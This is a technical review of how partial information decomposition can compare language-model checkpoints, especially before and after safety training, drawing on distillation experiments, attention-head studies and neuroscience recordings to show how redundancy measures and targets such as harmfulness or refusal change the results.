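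Redundancy about the task does not have this problem. A student that copies Z has all of the teacher's information about the task, so the teacher's unique information is zero and the redundancy reaches its maximum, I(Y; T), whichever component is larger.

The theorem gives a reason not to judge safety training by how similar two checkpoints are overall. Suppose that one prompt in five is harmful and that, independently, half of all prompts are in French. B encodes both facts. A version that encodes only the language shares 1 bit with B, compared with 0.72 bits for a version that encodes only harmfulness. A general similarity score would therefore rank the version that no longer encodes harmfulness as closer to B.

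### The distillation experiments

The team built Redundant Information Distillation (RID) to use redundancy in training. It attaches a small filter network to the teacher and another to the student, and alternates between two phases. In one phase, the teacher's filter learns to predict the class while staying close to the output of the student's filter. In the other, the student and its filter learn to match the teacher's filter. This maximises a lower bound on BROJA's redundancy if the remaining mismatch between the filters carries no further information about the class, which the team assumed but did not test.

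Dissanayake and colleagues compared RID with VID, a method that maximises overall mutual information, and with ordinary training without a teacher. They ran RID and VID with both a trained teacher and a randomly initialised one. The table gives the students' accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on a set of photographs of 200 bird species.

| Method | CIFAR-100, trained teacher | CIFAR-100, untrained teacher | Birds, trained teacher | Birds, untrained teacher |
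|---|---|---|---|---|
| RID | 50% | 41% | 65% | 33% |
| VID | 67% | 20% | 70% | 11% |
| No teacher | 43% | 43% | 36% | 36% |

RID lost little accuracy when the teacher was useless, as expected from the theorem. But with a good teacher, VID was better by 17 points on CIFAR-100 and by 5 on the bird dataset. The two did equally well only on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes. Targeting redundancy protected the students against irrelevant information but did not generally make them more accurate.

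The decomposition gave the expected results. With a trained teacher, the teacher's unique information fell and the redundancy rose as the student trained. With an untrained teacher, both stayed close to zero, even though students trained with RID or without a teacher still learned about the classes from the data. A safety study could include a similar check by pairing a checkpoint with a randomly initialised network.

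The estimates are coarse, though. For CIFAR-10, the team reduced each representation to ten principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and then sorted the images into ten clusters. For CIFAR-100, it used five components and three clusters. The sample-size rule of Lorenz and colleagues requires 4,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 3,600 for CIFAR-100, and each test set has 10,000. But identifying one of 100 classes takes 6.64 bits. Three clusters can carry at most 1.58 bits, and the two networks' clusters together at most 3.17, so the CIFAR-100 decomposition covers less than half of the information about the class. The team could not compute a decomposition for the birds because the representations were too large.

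Principal components also bring back the problem the theorem describes, because they keep the directions with the most variation whether or not those directions matter for the task. In a language model, most variation between prompts is unrelated to harm. It is therefore better to compare checkpoints by compressing the activations with a probe trained on the target, which is closer to what Goel and colleagues did.

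### How the target changes the answer

Goel and colleagues point out that their framework needs only two versions of a model and would apply to other pairs. Using it to study safety training would mainly require changing the target, most obviously to whether a prompt is harmful, whether the model refuses it, or what the prompt is about.

A small example shows how much depends on this choice. Half of all prompts are harmful. Before training, the model refuses half of the harmful prompts, and afterwards it refuses all of them. It never refuses a harmless one. If each version's representation records only whether that version refuses, the decompositions are as follows, in bits, under any measure with non-negative parts:

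| Target | Lost (unique to B) | Gained (unique to A) | Retained (redundant) | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt is harmful | 0 | 0.689 | 0.311 | 0 |
| A refuses | 0 | 0.689 | 0.311 | 0 |
| B refuses | 0.5 | 0 | 0.311 | 0 |
| A and B behave differently | 0 to 0.123 | 0.189 to 0.311 | 0 to 0.123 | 0.377 to 0.5 |

If the target is harmfulness, the training only added information. If the target is B's refusals, the training seems to have removed half a bit, because A treats all harmful prompts alike, so its behaviour no longer indicates which ones B used to answer. If the target is whether the behaviour changed, much of the information is synergistic, because that target is the exclusive-or of A's and B's refusals.

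Using one model's output as the target restricts what the decomposition can find. If model A picks its words without randomness and the layer is late enough in the computation, A's representation contains everything that determines A's refusals. B then can't have unique information about them, so the study could never find a loss. A label that people assign to the prompts in advance doesn't have this restriction, so it is the safer choice when the question is what training removed.

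### Harmfulness and refusal in real models

Harmfulness and refusal are different targets within the model as well as by definition, because models represent them separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful and harmless prompts, with both accepted and refused examples of each. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped mainly by whether the prompt was harmful. At the last token of the whole input, which includes the formatting after the instruction, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

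Zhao and colleagues then shifted the activations in the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and separately in the direction associated with refusal. Either shift made the models refuse harmless instructions. But when they added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, the harmfulness shift changed the answer to yes, while the refusal shift generally left it at no.

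A study needs both refused and answered examples of harmful and harmless prompts to separate harmfulness from refusal. If a model refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one, the two variables are identical and no decomposition can separate them. Harmless prompts written to look harmful help with this. Cao and colleagues tested their probes on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of such prompts. In the original chat models, the probe at the end of the formatting flagged 47% to 83% of them, while the probe at the end of the request flagged 1% to 6%.

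Harmfulness may be the better-defined target, but the two checkpoints may differ little in how they encode it. According to work that Cao and colleagues cite, base models already encode harmfulness before any chat training, and Cao and colleagues' frozen probes kept almost all of their separation at the end of the request. A decomposition at that token would probably show almost everything as retained. On requests from sources absent from the probes' training data, the probes kept a median of 84% of their separation in models whose refusals had weakened, so a more varied set of prompts could show a larger difference.

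At the end of the formatting, PID could miss the change that matters most. Fine-tuning moved the probe's scores for harmful requests at that position towards the harmless side, and moved them further in models whose refusals had weakened more. The scores still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly (at least 0.981, where 1 is perfect). PID is unaffected by changes that preserve the information, such as shifting or rescaling the scores, so with harmfulness as the target it would probably show most of the information as retained. But the model's later layers may depend on the size of the signal.

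Part of the change was a rearrangement of the same information. In the models with weakened refusals, the frozen probe kept a median of 38% of its separation, but a probe retrained on each new model recovered 67%. A study comparing checkpoints should train a probe for each one, or it will count the rearranged information as lost.

Using refusal as the target would probably give a clearer result. The probe's scores on a fine-tuned model's activations separated the harmful requests that the model answered from those it refused, with medians between 0.70 and 0.96 across models, where 0.5 is chance. Scores on the original model's activations separated the same requests less well, at 0.45 to 0.68. These scores suggest that, in PID terms, much of the information about which requests the fine-tuned model answers is unique to that model, though Cao and colleagues did not compute a decomposition.

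Topic is the natural target when a developer wants a model to lose knowledge of a subject, as in unlearning. In other safety studies, topic is mainly a confounder, for the reason Zhang and colleagues gave about their own probes. One remedy is to pair harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic and include both topic and harmfulness in the target. With five topics, the target has ten values. If each checkpoint's score has eight levels, the rule of Lorenz and colleagues then requires more than 2,560 prompts.

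### A study that existing data would allow

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied a cross-checkpoint decomposition to safety training. The worked examples Riedl and Rosas gave in October cover attention heads, teams of AI agents, and people working with AI. In a paper from the same month, Halder and colleagues use PID to study how language models reason.

A first attempt would not need new models, because Cao and colleagues have released their code, probes, scores and answer labels. Their evaluation set has 576 requests, half harmful and half harmless, which is slightly more than the 512 that the discrete rule requires for a yes-or-no target and eight levels per checkpoint. The fine-tuning they studied was harmless but sometimes weakened refusals, so the result would describe the erosion of safety training, not the training itself. It would still show whether PID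 detects anything that the probe scores do not.

To study safety training itself, the sources would be a model just before and just after that stage. The team would also need a comparison model, because fine-tuning changes the activations at the last token of the formatting whatever the data are about. Cao and colleagues showed this with a probe for the length of a request, a property unrelated to harm. At that token, the probe kept a median of only 72% of its separation in models that still refused, and 58% in those whose refusals had weakened. A researcher who finds a loss after safety training should therefore fine-tune the same starting model on unrelated data for the same number of steps, and check that the loss is smaller in that model.

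## Decomposing each checkpoint separately and comparing the results

The within-checkpoint design decomposes each version of a model separately. It works with any number of checkpoints and doesn't require matching one model's activations with another's. Two teams have used it to follow a model through training, one with a language model and the other with models that also take images. Neither team studied safety training, and the parts they measured don't correspond to information lost, gained or retained.

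### Attention heads as sources

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used attention heads as their sources. They used 60 prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to writing an empathetic dialogue, and recorded the length (L2 norm) of each head's output vector at each of the 100 tokens generated per prompt. DeepSeek V2 Lite sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, so they used the experts' outputs for that model instead.

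For each pair of heads, they decomposed the information that the pair's values at one token carry about its values at the next:

I(X₁, X₂; X₁′, X₂′)

X₁ and X₂ are the two heads' current values, and the primes mark the next token. An extension of PID called integrated information decomposition divides this information by how the sources and the targets each carry it, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts. The team used two of them. Persistent redundancy is information that each head carries on its own at both tokens, and persistent synergy is information that only the pair together carries at both tokens.

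For each head, they averaged each quantity over all prompts and all pairs that include that head. They then ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank. In models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, this difference was highest in the middle layers and lowest in the early and late layers. They call the middle layers a "synergistic core", after a similar finding in the human brain.

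Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the same method to Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma 3 on ten maths questions and also found the most synergistic heads in the middle layers. The profile was less sharp when they measured only the feed-forward parts of each layer, so its shape depends on which components are measured.

### Synergy between heads that never interact

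Unconnected heads can have a high synergy score under MMI, the measure Zhang and colleagues used, even though the word "synergy" suggests that the heads work together. Riedl and Rosas report that the first study also used MMI, although its methods section gives the formula for I_min.

With MMI, persistent redundancy is the smallest of the four mutual informations between one head now and one head at the next token. Persistent synergy is the total minus the other 15 parts. The table applies these definitions to three pairs of heads, where each head has two possible values, over many responses with random starting values.

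| Pair of heads | Total | Persistent redundancy | Persistent synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads keep the same shared value | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each head changes at random, but whether they match stays the same | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each head keeps its own value, independently of the other | 2 | 0 | 2 |

(All amounts are in bits. In the last row some of the other parts are negative, so all 16 still add up to 2.)

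Only the second pair carries joint information in the intended sense, but the third pair, whose heads never interact, has twice as much persistent synergy. As in the two-bit copy, this happens because MMI counts equal amounts of information as shared. A measure that gives zero redundancy for the two-bit copy would also give zero persistent synergy for the third pair.

The ranking can therefore separate heads that duplicate others from heads that don't, but within the second group it can't distinguish heads that combine information from heads that carry independent information. If a layer's rank rises during training, its heads may have started to combine information, or they may only have stopped duplicating each other.

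### Ranks over the course of training

In Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis of Pythia-1B, the earliest checkpoints showed no pattern across layers. The middle layers then rose in the ranking until the plot of rank by layer settled into an upside-down U. Because the architecture stayed the same, this is good evidence that pretraining changes how heads relate to each other. It is much weaker evidence of how large the change was or which heads changed.

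Ranks only show how heads compare with each other, so if training doubled the synergy of every head, no rank would change. The difference between the two ranks also averages zero over all heads in every checkpoint, so a rise in one layer forces a fall elsewhere. If safety training made only the last few layers more synergistic, some heads in the middle layers would drop in the ranking and look more redundant, even though they hadn't changed. The team also rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, so a faint pattern and a strong one can look alike.

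Comparing the raw amounts creates a different problem, because a change in noise alone can turn a mostly synergistic system into a mostly redundant one. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two correlated Gaussian sources and a target that is their average plus random noise. With a noise variance of 1, the sources carry 2 bits about the target, which MMI splits into 1.12 bits of synergy and 0.88 of redundancy. With a variance of 100, they carry 0.10 bits, split into 0.03 of synergy and 0.07 of redundancy, even though they contribute to the target exactly as before. Dividing by the total does not correct this, because synergy's share still falls from 56% to 26%.

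They solve this by generating many random systems with the same total information as the real system and reporting where the real system falls among them. This reversed the conclusion for brain recordings from people who had taken psychedelic drugs. The raw synergy fell, but it was higher than expected for the total information. Fine-tuning can easily change how predictable a model's heads are from one token to the next, so a comparison of B and A needs the same correction.

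Even then, the comparison would miss some changes. Safety training could turn a head's output from a direction that favours answering to one that favours refusing without changing any result, because the length of the output doesn't depend on its direction. Doubling the output's strength would also leave the results the same, because mutual information doesn't depend on scale. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using a single number per head is a simplification.

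### Removing the high-ranking heads, and training them

To test whether the ranking matters for behaviour, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched heads off in order of rank and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The probabilities changed more when the most synergistic heads were switched off first than when heads were switched off in random order. They also added noise to the top quarter of heads and tested the models on the MATH benchmark. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the synergistic heads and least when it was in the redundant ones. Zhang and colleagues found the same order when they removed heads from Gemma 3.

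The ranking identifies heads that the models depend on, but cooperation between heads is only one possible explanation. Removing a head that carries independent information can also do more damage than removing a redundant one, because no other head carries the same information. A random selection also includes heads from every layer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of synergy from the effect of being in the middle of the network.

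The evidence for cooperation is better in small networks where the task is known. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) trained networks either to copy one input bit or to compute the exclusive-or of two. Removing synergistic neurons did more damage than removing others, especially in the exclusive-or networks, which have to combine their inputs. Switching neurons off at random during training made the hidden layers more redundant and the networks more robust.

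Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, choosing the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs of each. They tested both reinforcement learning on the MATH training set for 5,000 steps and supervised fine-tuning on OpenMathInstruct-2.

With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic heads gave the highest accuracy on MATH. The team reports the gaps as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread between runs. The gap was about 5.0 against the redundant heads and 1.4 against the random ones. With so few runs, a standard approximation gives 95% ranges of roughly 2.5 to 7.5 and 0 to 2.8, so the advantage over random heads is much less certain. Hedges' g also does not show how many percentage points the model gained.

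Supervised fine-tuning showed no significant difference between the three choices. The team's explanation is that supervised training encourages memorisation, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. But the two versions also used different data, which could explain some of the contrast.

This experiment shows which heads are worth training if a developer can train only half of them, but not which heads change in ordinary training, when all of them are free to change. The team chose the heads by their ranks before training and did not report the ranks afterwards. A safety study would have to train the whole model and decompose it before and after.

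### More than two heads at a time

Both studies of attention heads used pairs, which can't reveal information available only from three heads together, such as the exclusive-or of all three. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) points out that small groups can also overstate synergy. Suppose two heads must be read together to reveal whether a prompt is harmful, while a third reveals it by itself. The pair looks synergistic, but an observer of the whole layer needs only the third head. Results from pairs therefore give neither an upper nor a lower limit on the synergy in the full layer.

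A full decomposition soon becomes impossible as sources are added, because the number of parts grows from 7,579 for five sources to more than 7.8 million for six. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore built image classifiers with layers of only five neurons. Using shared exclusions, they calculated how many neurons an observer must read together, on average, to get a piece of information about the correct label. This number fell over training, although in some networks it first rose slightly.

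Training eventually made information less synergistic in those classifiers, whereas a synergistic region appeared in Pythia-1B. These results are compatible because one team measured information about a label, while the other measured information about the heads' own next values and used a different redundancy measure. The claim that "training increases synergy" is therefore meaningless without a specified target. For safety training, the natural target would again be harmfulness or refusal, which neither study of attention heads used.

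Researchers can go beyond pairs in two ways. Ehrlich and colleagues combine neurons into a few larger sources and prove that, with groups of d neurons, the true average lies between the grouped result and d times that result. A researcher who already knows which heads matter can instead study only those. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) covers all 1,024 subsets of ten heads in GPT-2 small, in about 21 minutes on one processor.

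### Images and text as the sources

Xiu and colleagues treated a vision-language model's image and text inputs as the sources, and the answer the model chose on multiple-choice questions as the target. They applied the BATCH estimator for BROJA to 26 models from 11 families, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. To find out what a model would answer from one input alone, they replaced the other with noise with the same average and spread.

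On two of their four benchmarks, models with more synergy between image and text were clearly more accurate (rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.74). On the other two, which depend more on knowledge in the language model, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.43. When they removed the images as a check, models with more synergy lost more accuracy, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.74 on the first two benchmarks and 0.46 and 0.40 on the others.

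They followed the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of only one model, LLaVA-1.5, through training. They repeated its official training and saved four checkpoints in each of two stages. The first stage trains only a projector, which connects the image encoder to the language model. The second, visual instruction tuning, also trains the language model. Synergy and the information unique to the text stayed low throughout the first stage and rose sharply in the second. The increase was mostly in synergy for the smaller model and in information unique to the text for the larger one.

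This is the clearest published example of PID linking a change to a particular stage of training, but some of the contrast may come from the method. The language model's weights don't change in the first stage, so its answers from text alone can't change much either. When a model's combined score for all the listed answers falls below a threshold, Xiu and colleagues replace its prediction with equal odds, which removes all information from that question. Part of the later rise could therefore reflect the model learning to give one of the listed answers. They report that moving the threshold made almost no difference for four finished models, but a half-trained model could be more sensitive to it.

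A safety study could use the same design, with two features of the prompt as the sources and the model's refusals as the target. Suppose half of all prompts are about weapons and, independently, half ask for step-by-step instructions. B refuses everything about weapons, and A refuses only requests for instructions about weapons. For B, the topic provides 1 bit of unique information about refusals. For A, both MMI and BROJA give 0.311 bits of redundancy, 0.5 bits of synergy and no unique information. The comparison would show that the model had stopped refusing on topic alone, which the cross-checkpoint parts do not describe.

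### Synergy as a test for emergence

Riedl and Rosas want to use synergy much more widely. Researchers speak of "synergy" or "emergence" when attention heads interact, when a team of AI agents does better than one agent, and when a person and an AI together solve a problem that neither could solve alone. Riedl and Rosas argue that these claims can't be compared or refuted without a common criterion. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. They also argue that simpler measures mix synergy with redundancy.

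The difficulty lies in detecting synergy. One of their tests asks whether two parts have positive synergy about their joint future. With MMI, the two unconnected heads in the table pass this test with 1 bit. Another test uses a summary V of the whole system and compares how well V predicts its own future with how well the individual parts do:

Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σₖ I(Xₖ; V′)

Ψ is correctly zero if V consists of both heads' values, but it is 1 bit if V is whether the two heads match, even though the heads never interact. Riedl and Rosas warn that a positive score can come from the choice of summary in this way, and that redundancy can make the score negative even when there is synergy. They recommend comparing every score with a null model. For unconnected heads, a suitable null model would shift one head's series in time relative to the other's. Each head would stay as predictable as before,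 so the score would not change, which would show that it did not come from interaction.

MMI also makes their criterion easy to satisfy, because it inflates synergy as much as redundancy. A positive value is therefore weak evidence of synergy, though a value of zero would be strong evidence against it.

Their example of people working with AI avoids this problem. On questions that neither the person nor the AI can answer alone, each source carries almost no information by itself, so redundancy and unique information must both be close to zero. Any information the two provide together is then synergy under any measure with non-negative parts. A safety study could look for a similar case, where no single head predicts refusal but a group of heads does.

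Riedl and Rosas also rank evidence about synergy in five steps, from lowest to highest: detecting it, locating it, showing that it has effects, controlling it and predicting it. They place the reinforcement-learning experiment at the "control" step. That seems too high, because the experiment controlled which heads could change and measured accuracy, but didn't show that synergy itself had changed.

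Riedl and Rosas associate synergy with efficiency and fragility, and redundancy with robustness, so more synergy isn't necessarily better for safety training. If several heads each detect a harmful request, the model may still refuse when one of them fails. A developer might therefore prefer training that makes this signal more redundant.

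## Evidence from recordings of neurons and brains

Neuroscientists have often decomposed the information in the same cells, or the same people, under two conditions separately and compared the results, as in the within-checkpoint design. These studies can't show which information a change of condition removed, but they do show how far a conclusion about change depends on the redundancy measure, the number of samples and the total amount of information.

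### Fifteen neurons before and during a drug

The closest parallel to comparing checkpoints before and after fine-tuning is an experiment on large neurons in the rat's cortex. Input near the cell body largely determines whether these neurons fire, and input at the far end of a long dendrite can amplify the response. Schulz, Kay and colleagues (2021), in *GABAB Receptor-Mediated Regulation of Dendro-Somatic Synergy in Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons*, injected currents of different strengths through one electrode at the cell body and another in the dendrite. They then puffed baclofen, a drug that inhibits the dendrite, onto the same neuron and repeated the injections.

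Each neuron received between 25 and 49 combinations of currents. The team cut the recordings into segments of 120 milliseconds. The sources were the average currents at the cell body (S) and in the dendrite (D), each sorted into four levels. The target was whether the neuron fired no spikes, one spike or more. For each neuron, the team analysed the same combinations with and without the drug, so different inputs could not explain a difference in the results.

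Using BROJA on 16 neurons, Schulz and colleagues found that the information unique to the cell-body current rose from 49% to 73% of the joint information, while synergy fell. In *A Comparison of Partial Information Decompositions*, Kay, Schulz and Phillips (2022) applied five measures to 15 neurons from the same experiment. Four of these appear above. The fifth, dependency constraints, calculates unique information from how the joint information changes as a researcher imposes different pairwise relationships on an otherwise random distribution.

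The table gives the median of each part before and during the drug, as a percentage of the joint information.

| Measure | Unique to cell body | Unique to dendrite | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BROJA | 49.7 → 74.5 | 0.7 → 0.7 | 11.9 → 5.0 | 38.6 → 21.1 |
| Dependency constraints | 51.9 → 74.6 | 10.3 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 2.7 | 32.2 → 17.7 |
| Common change in surprisal | 47.7 → 70.0 | 6.7 → −0.1 | 7.4 → 4.7 | 34.3 → 23.2 |
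| Finn and Lizier | −27.8 → −12.7 | −67.8 → −81.7 | 86.6 → 88.4 | 112.4 → 106.3 |
| Shared exclusions | 18.5 → 19.2 | −24.2 → −22.2 | 38.3 → 42.9 | 65.1 → 58.7 |

The first three measures give similar results, but the other two differ widely from them and from each other. Before the drug, redundancy was 5% of the information under one measure and 87% under another. Under Finn and Lizier's measure, synergy exceeds the total information the two currents provide together, which is possible only because the unique parts are negative.

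Two of the published medians for shared exclusions must be wrong. During the drug, the cell-body current alone carried a median of 77.6% of the joint information, and the dendritic current alone carried 5.2%. For each current, unique information plus redundancy should be close to these figures, but for shared exclusions the sums are 62.1% and 20.7%. The paper separately reports the changes within each neuron, which imply that about 33% is unique to the cell body and −38% to the dendrite. Adding redundancy to those values does give sums close to 77.6% and 5.2%.

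Kay and colleagues recommend the first three measures for data like these, mainly because they give similar results. Agreement is a weak reason, because different formulas can share a bias. The team acknowledges that nobody knows the true size of the parts in a real neuron.

### Why the changes agree better than the levels

The measures agreed much better about what the drug changed. These are the median changes within neurons, in percentage points of the joint information:

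| Measure | Unique to cell body | Unique to dendrite | Redundancy | Synergy | Test for a change in redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BROJA | +26.6 | 0.0 | −7.4 | −14.9 | fell, p < 0.001 |
| Dependency constraints | +22.1 | −6.2 | −2.5 | −10.6 | fell, p < 0.001 |
| Common change in surprisal | +22.1 | −6.8 | −2.4 | −9.9 | fell, p < 0.006 |
| Finn and Lizier | +14.8 | −11.6 | +2.5 | −6.5 | no clear change, p = 0.2 |
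| Shared exclusions | +14.8 | −13.5 | +2.7 | −4.3 | rose, p < 0.006 |

All five measures show a fall in synergy, each with p < 0.001. Three also show a fall in redundancy, but one shows no clear change and one shows a rise. Kay and colleagues point out that five researchers, each using a different measure, would have agreed about synergy.

Some of this pattern follows from the equations of PID. If two measures differ in redundancy, they differ by the same amount in every other part. If this gap is δ₁ before the drug and δ₂ during it, the changes they give for each part differ by δ₂ − δ₁. When the gap stays constant, both measures give the same change for all four parts, however far apart their levels are.

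The equations don't require the gap to stay constant, so its stability is a finding about these neurons. The BROJA measure and Finn and Lizier's differ by 75 points in median redundancy before the drug and by 83 during it, but their median changes differ by only 8 to 12 points in each part. That difference is large enough to reverse the sign of a 7-point fall, but not of a 27-point rise or a 15-point fall. The measures disagree about whether redundancy rose or fell because the drug changed it less than the other parts.

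The conclusion about synergy is also safer because the totals fix the difference between synergy and redundancy. Based on the median changes, that difference fell by roughly 7 to 9 points, so a measure could have shown a rise in synergy only if its redundancy had risen by more than that. The totals also fix the difference between the two sources' unique information, so every measure must show the cell body's unique information rising relative to the dendrite's, by a median of 28 points (p < 0.0004).

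This is encouraging for comparisons within a checkpoint, where a constant gap between measures also cancels. It is less helpful for comparisons across checkpoints, where the loss is B's unique information in a single decomposition. Because the loss is a single value rather than a difference between two, the full disagreement between measures affects it. Subtracting the loss in a control model fine-tuned on unrelated data may cancel part of that disagreement.

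Having few trials weakens both kinds of agreement. The equations hold exactly in any sample, so all five measures reproduce the same errors in the totals, and their agreement doesn't show that the totals are right. The stability of the gap is also an estimate from small tables of counts. With three target values and four levels per current, the rule of Lorenz and colleagues requires more than 192 segments per neuron. A neuron with 25 combinations reaches this only if each combination yields eight segments, and segments from one recording are not independent samples.

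Taking differences removes only the bias that is the same in both conditions. Baclofen makes the neurons fire less, so some combinations of currents and spike counts become rarer and the bias can change. The difference between two estimates is also noisier than either estimate unless their random errors are correlated. Schulz and colleagues applied a bias correction, the jackknife, which recomputes the result with one sample left out at a time.

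### Comparing systems that carry different amounts of information

Kay and colleagues divided each part by the joint information before comparing the two conditions. This can mislead, because a change in noise alone can alter each part's share of the joint information, as Liardi and colleagues showed in their null-model study. The risk is lower in Kay and colleagues' neuron study, because the joint information covered similar ranges in the two conditions, 0.49 to 0.93 bits and 0.45 to 1.02 bits. Fine-tuning might change the joint information much more.

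The problem arises because the parts grow at different rates as total information increases. Liardi and colleagues drew 10,000 random Gaussian systems, each with a total of 1.44 bits, and found that unique information was the largest part in most of them. In random systems with 4.33 bits, synergy was the largest. A system can therefore have a large share of synergy merely because it carries a lot of information.

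In *Revealing the Dynamics of Neural Information Processing with Multivariate Information Decomposition*, Newman, Varley and colleagues (2022) review experiments that recorded from cultured slices of mouse cortex and measured synergy in groups of two source neurons and one target neuron. Synergy was consistently about a quarter of the information that the sources transferred to the target. Groups in the most densely connected part of the network had 2.7 times as much synergy as other groups. But that part of the network also transfers the most information, so the higher synergy doesn't show that its neurons combine information differently.

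The null-model method compares a system only with others that carry the same total:

1. Measure the total information in the real system and decompose it.
2. Draw a random system of the same type, with random connection strengths and random correlations.
3. Adjust its noise until it carries the same total.
4. Decompose the random system.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and report where each part of the real system ranks among the random ones.

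Step 3 has to change for a time series in which the same variables are both sources and target. In that case, scaling the noise scales the past and the future equally and leaves the total unchanged, so the team scales the connection strengths instead.

Liardi and colleagues applied the method to magnetic recordings of brain activity from people who had taken LSD (15), ketamine (19) or psilocybin (14). Each person also had a placebo recording. They repeatedly chose ten of 90 brain regions at random and split them into two groups of five. The sources were the two groups' current activity, and the target was the activity of all ten regions at the next time step.

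The result depended on how the parts were scaled. In bits, all the parts were lower under every drug than under placebo, because the total had fallen. As shares of the total, most changes were not significant and the rest were inconsistent across drugs. When normalised against random systems with the same total, synergy was higher and redundancy lower under all three drugs. These results used MMI, and the rise in normalised synergy also appeared with two other measures in the team's supporting analyses.

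A developer who wants to know how much information about harm a model lost needs the raw result, in bits. The normalised result is better for checking whether training changed how attention heads divide the information.

Liardi and colleagues also argue that normalising with null models brings different measures closer together. They tested whether MMI and common change in surprisal agreed about which people's synergy changed most. When they divided by the total, the correlations between the two measures were 0.07 for LSD, 0.22 for ketamine and −0.44 for psilocybin. With null models, they were 0.69, 0.74 and 0.79. However, the team treats these separate results as illustrations and relies on a model that pools all three drugs. In that model, the correlation rose only from −0.10 to 0.11, which is a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.001) but still weak agreement.

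The method also requires choosing which random systems are a fair comparison. The drug results held when the team built the random systems from connection strengths estimated in the real recordings. The rank can jump when a part reaches exactly zero, because that part is also zero in many of the random systems. Liardi and colleagues recommend treating such cases separately. These cases could be common when comparing checkpoints, since MMI always sets at least one unique part to zero.

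### The synergistic core in the human brain

The "synergistic core" that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reported in language models takes its name from a study of brain scans. In *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022) analysed functional MRI scans of 100 people at rest. They divided the brain into 232 regions and calculated the persistent redundancy and persistent synergy of every pair. They then ranked the regions the same way Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues later ranked attention heads.

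Redundancy ranked relatively high in regions that handle movement and the senses, and synergy in regions associated with memory, social cognition and cognitive control. The team linked its map to cognition by matching it against 24 topics in a database of thousands of published brain-imaging studies. The team also found that humans rely on synergy more than other primates do, and that the most synergistic regions expanded most in human evolution.

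The brain result has more support than the language-model result because several independent kinds of data point to the same regions. However, most of that support concerns where the synergistic regions are, and it doesn't establish that their synergy comes from regions combining information. Pairs of regions without a direct anatomical connection had relatively more synergy than pairs with one, and pairs with less similar activity also tended to have more. Luppi and colleagues suggest that indirect routes give more opportunity to integrate different streams of information. But under MMI, two regions that never influence each other would show the same pattern, as the two unconnected attention heads did in the previous section.

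A second measure could help separate these explanations, especially one that finds no redundancy in the two-bit copy. Liardi and colleagues cite an early version of the brain study as a case where several measures gave qualitatively similar results, which makes it less likely that the map of regions is an artefact of one formula. The synergy in some pairs could still come from independent activity, because a ranking can stay the same while the underlying amounts change.

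### Brains before and after ultrasound

*Understanding the high-order network plasticity mechanisms of ultrasound neuromodulation* (Gatica, Atkinson-Clement and colleagues, 2025) used the same quantities to look for the effects of an intervention. The team scanned 22 people at rest for about 14 minutes. On a later day, each person received 80 seconds of focused ultrasound, aimed at the right inferior frontal cortex in 11 people and at the right thalamus in the other 11, and was then scanned for about 42 minutes. Using MMI, the team compared the ranks of 84 regions with and without stimulation.

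After frontal stimulation, redundancy fell in several regions of the right frontal lobe. After stimulation of the thalamus, synergy rose in the right thalamus, and other changes appeared in the temporal lobe, the cingulate cortex and the basal ganglia. The change in the thalamus is the most persuasive result, because ultrasound should affect the region it targets.

The wider pattern is much less certain. With 84 regions, two quantities and two targets, there were 336 comparisons. Gatica and colleagues describe a permutation test for each region. If they used the usual threshold of 0.05 and did not correct for the number of regions, about 17 comparisons would have been significant by chance, and they name 22.

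The design also lacked some advantages of the neuron study. Each person served in both conditions, but the regional test treated the two sets of scans as separate samples, so it didn't use the changes within each person. The scans without stimulation always came first, on a different day, and were a third as long. Since short recordings overstate synergy, unequal lengths can create a difference where none exists. Ranking removes the part of this bias that is the same in every region. Gatica and colleagues list the small sample, the separate days and the single redundancy measure as limitations.

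Most of these problems are easy to avoid with language models. A researcher can give both checkpoints the same prompts, record equal amounts of data from each and pair the results by prompt.

### From neurons to networks

*A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (2024) separates the "extrinsic" information that turns sensory signals into behaviour from the "intrinsic" information in the brain's spontaneous activity. The brain scans concern intrinsic information, or how well the brain's activity predicts its own next state. The neuron study is closer to the extrinsic kind, because its sources were inputs that the researchers controlled and its target was the cell's output. It is therefore the better guide to whether a model still registers harm, which is also an extrinsic question.

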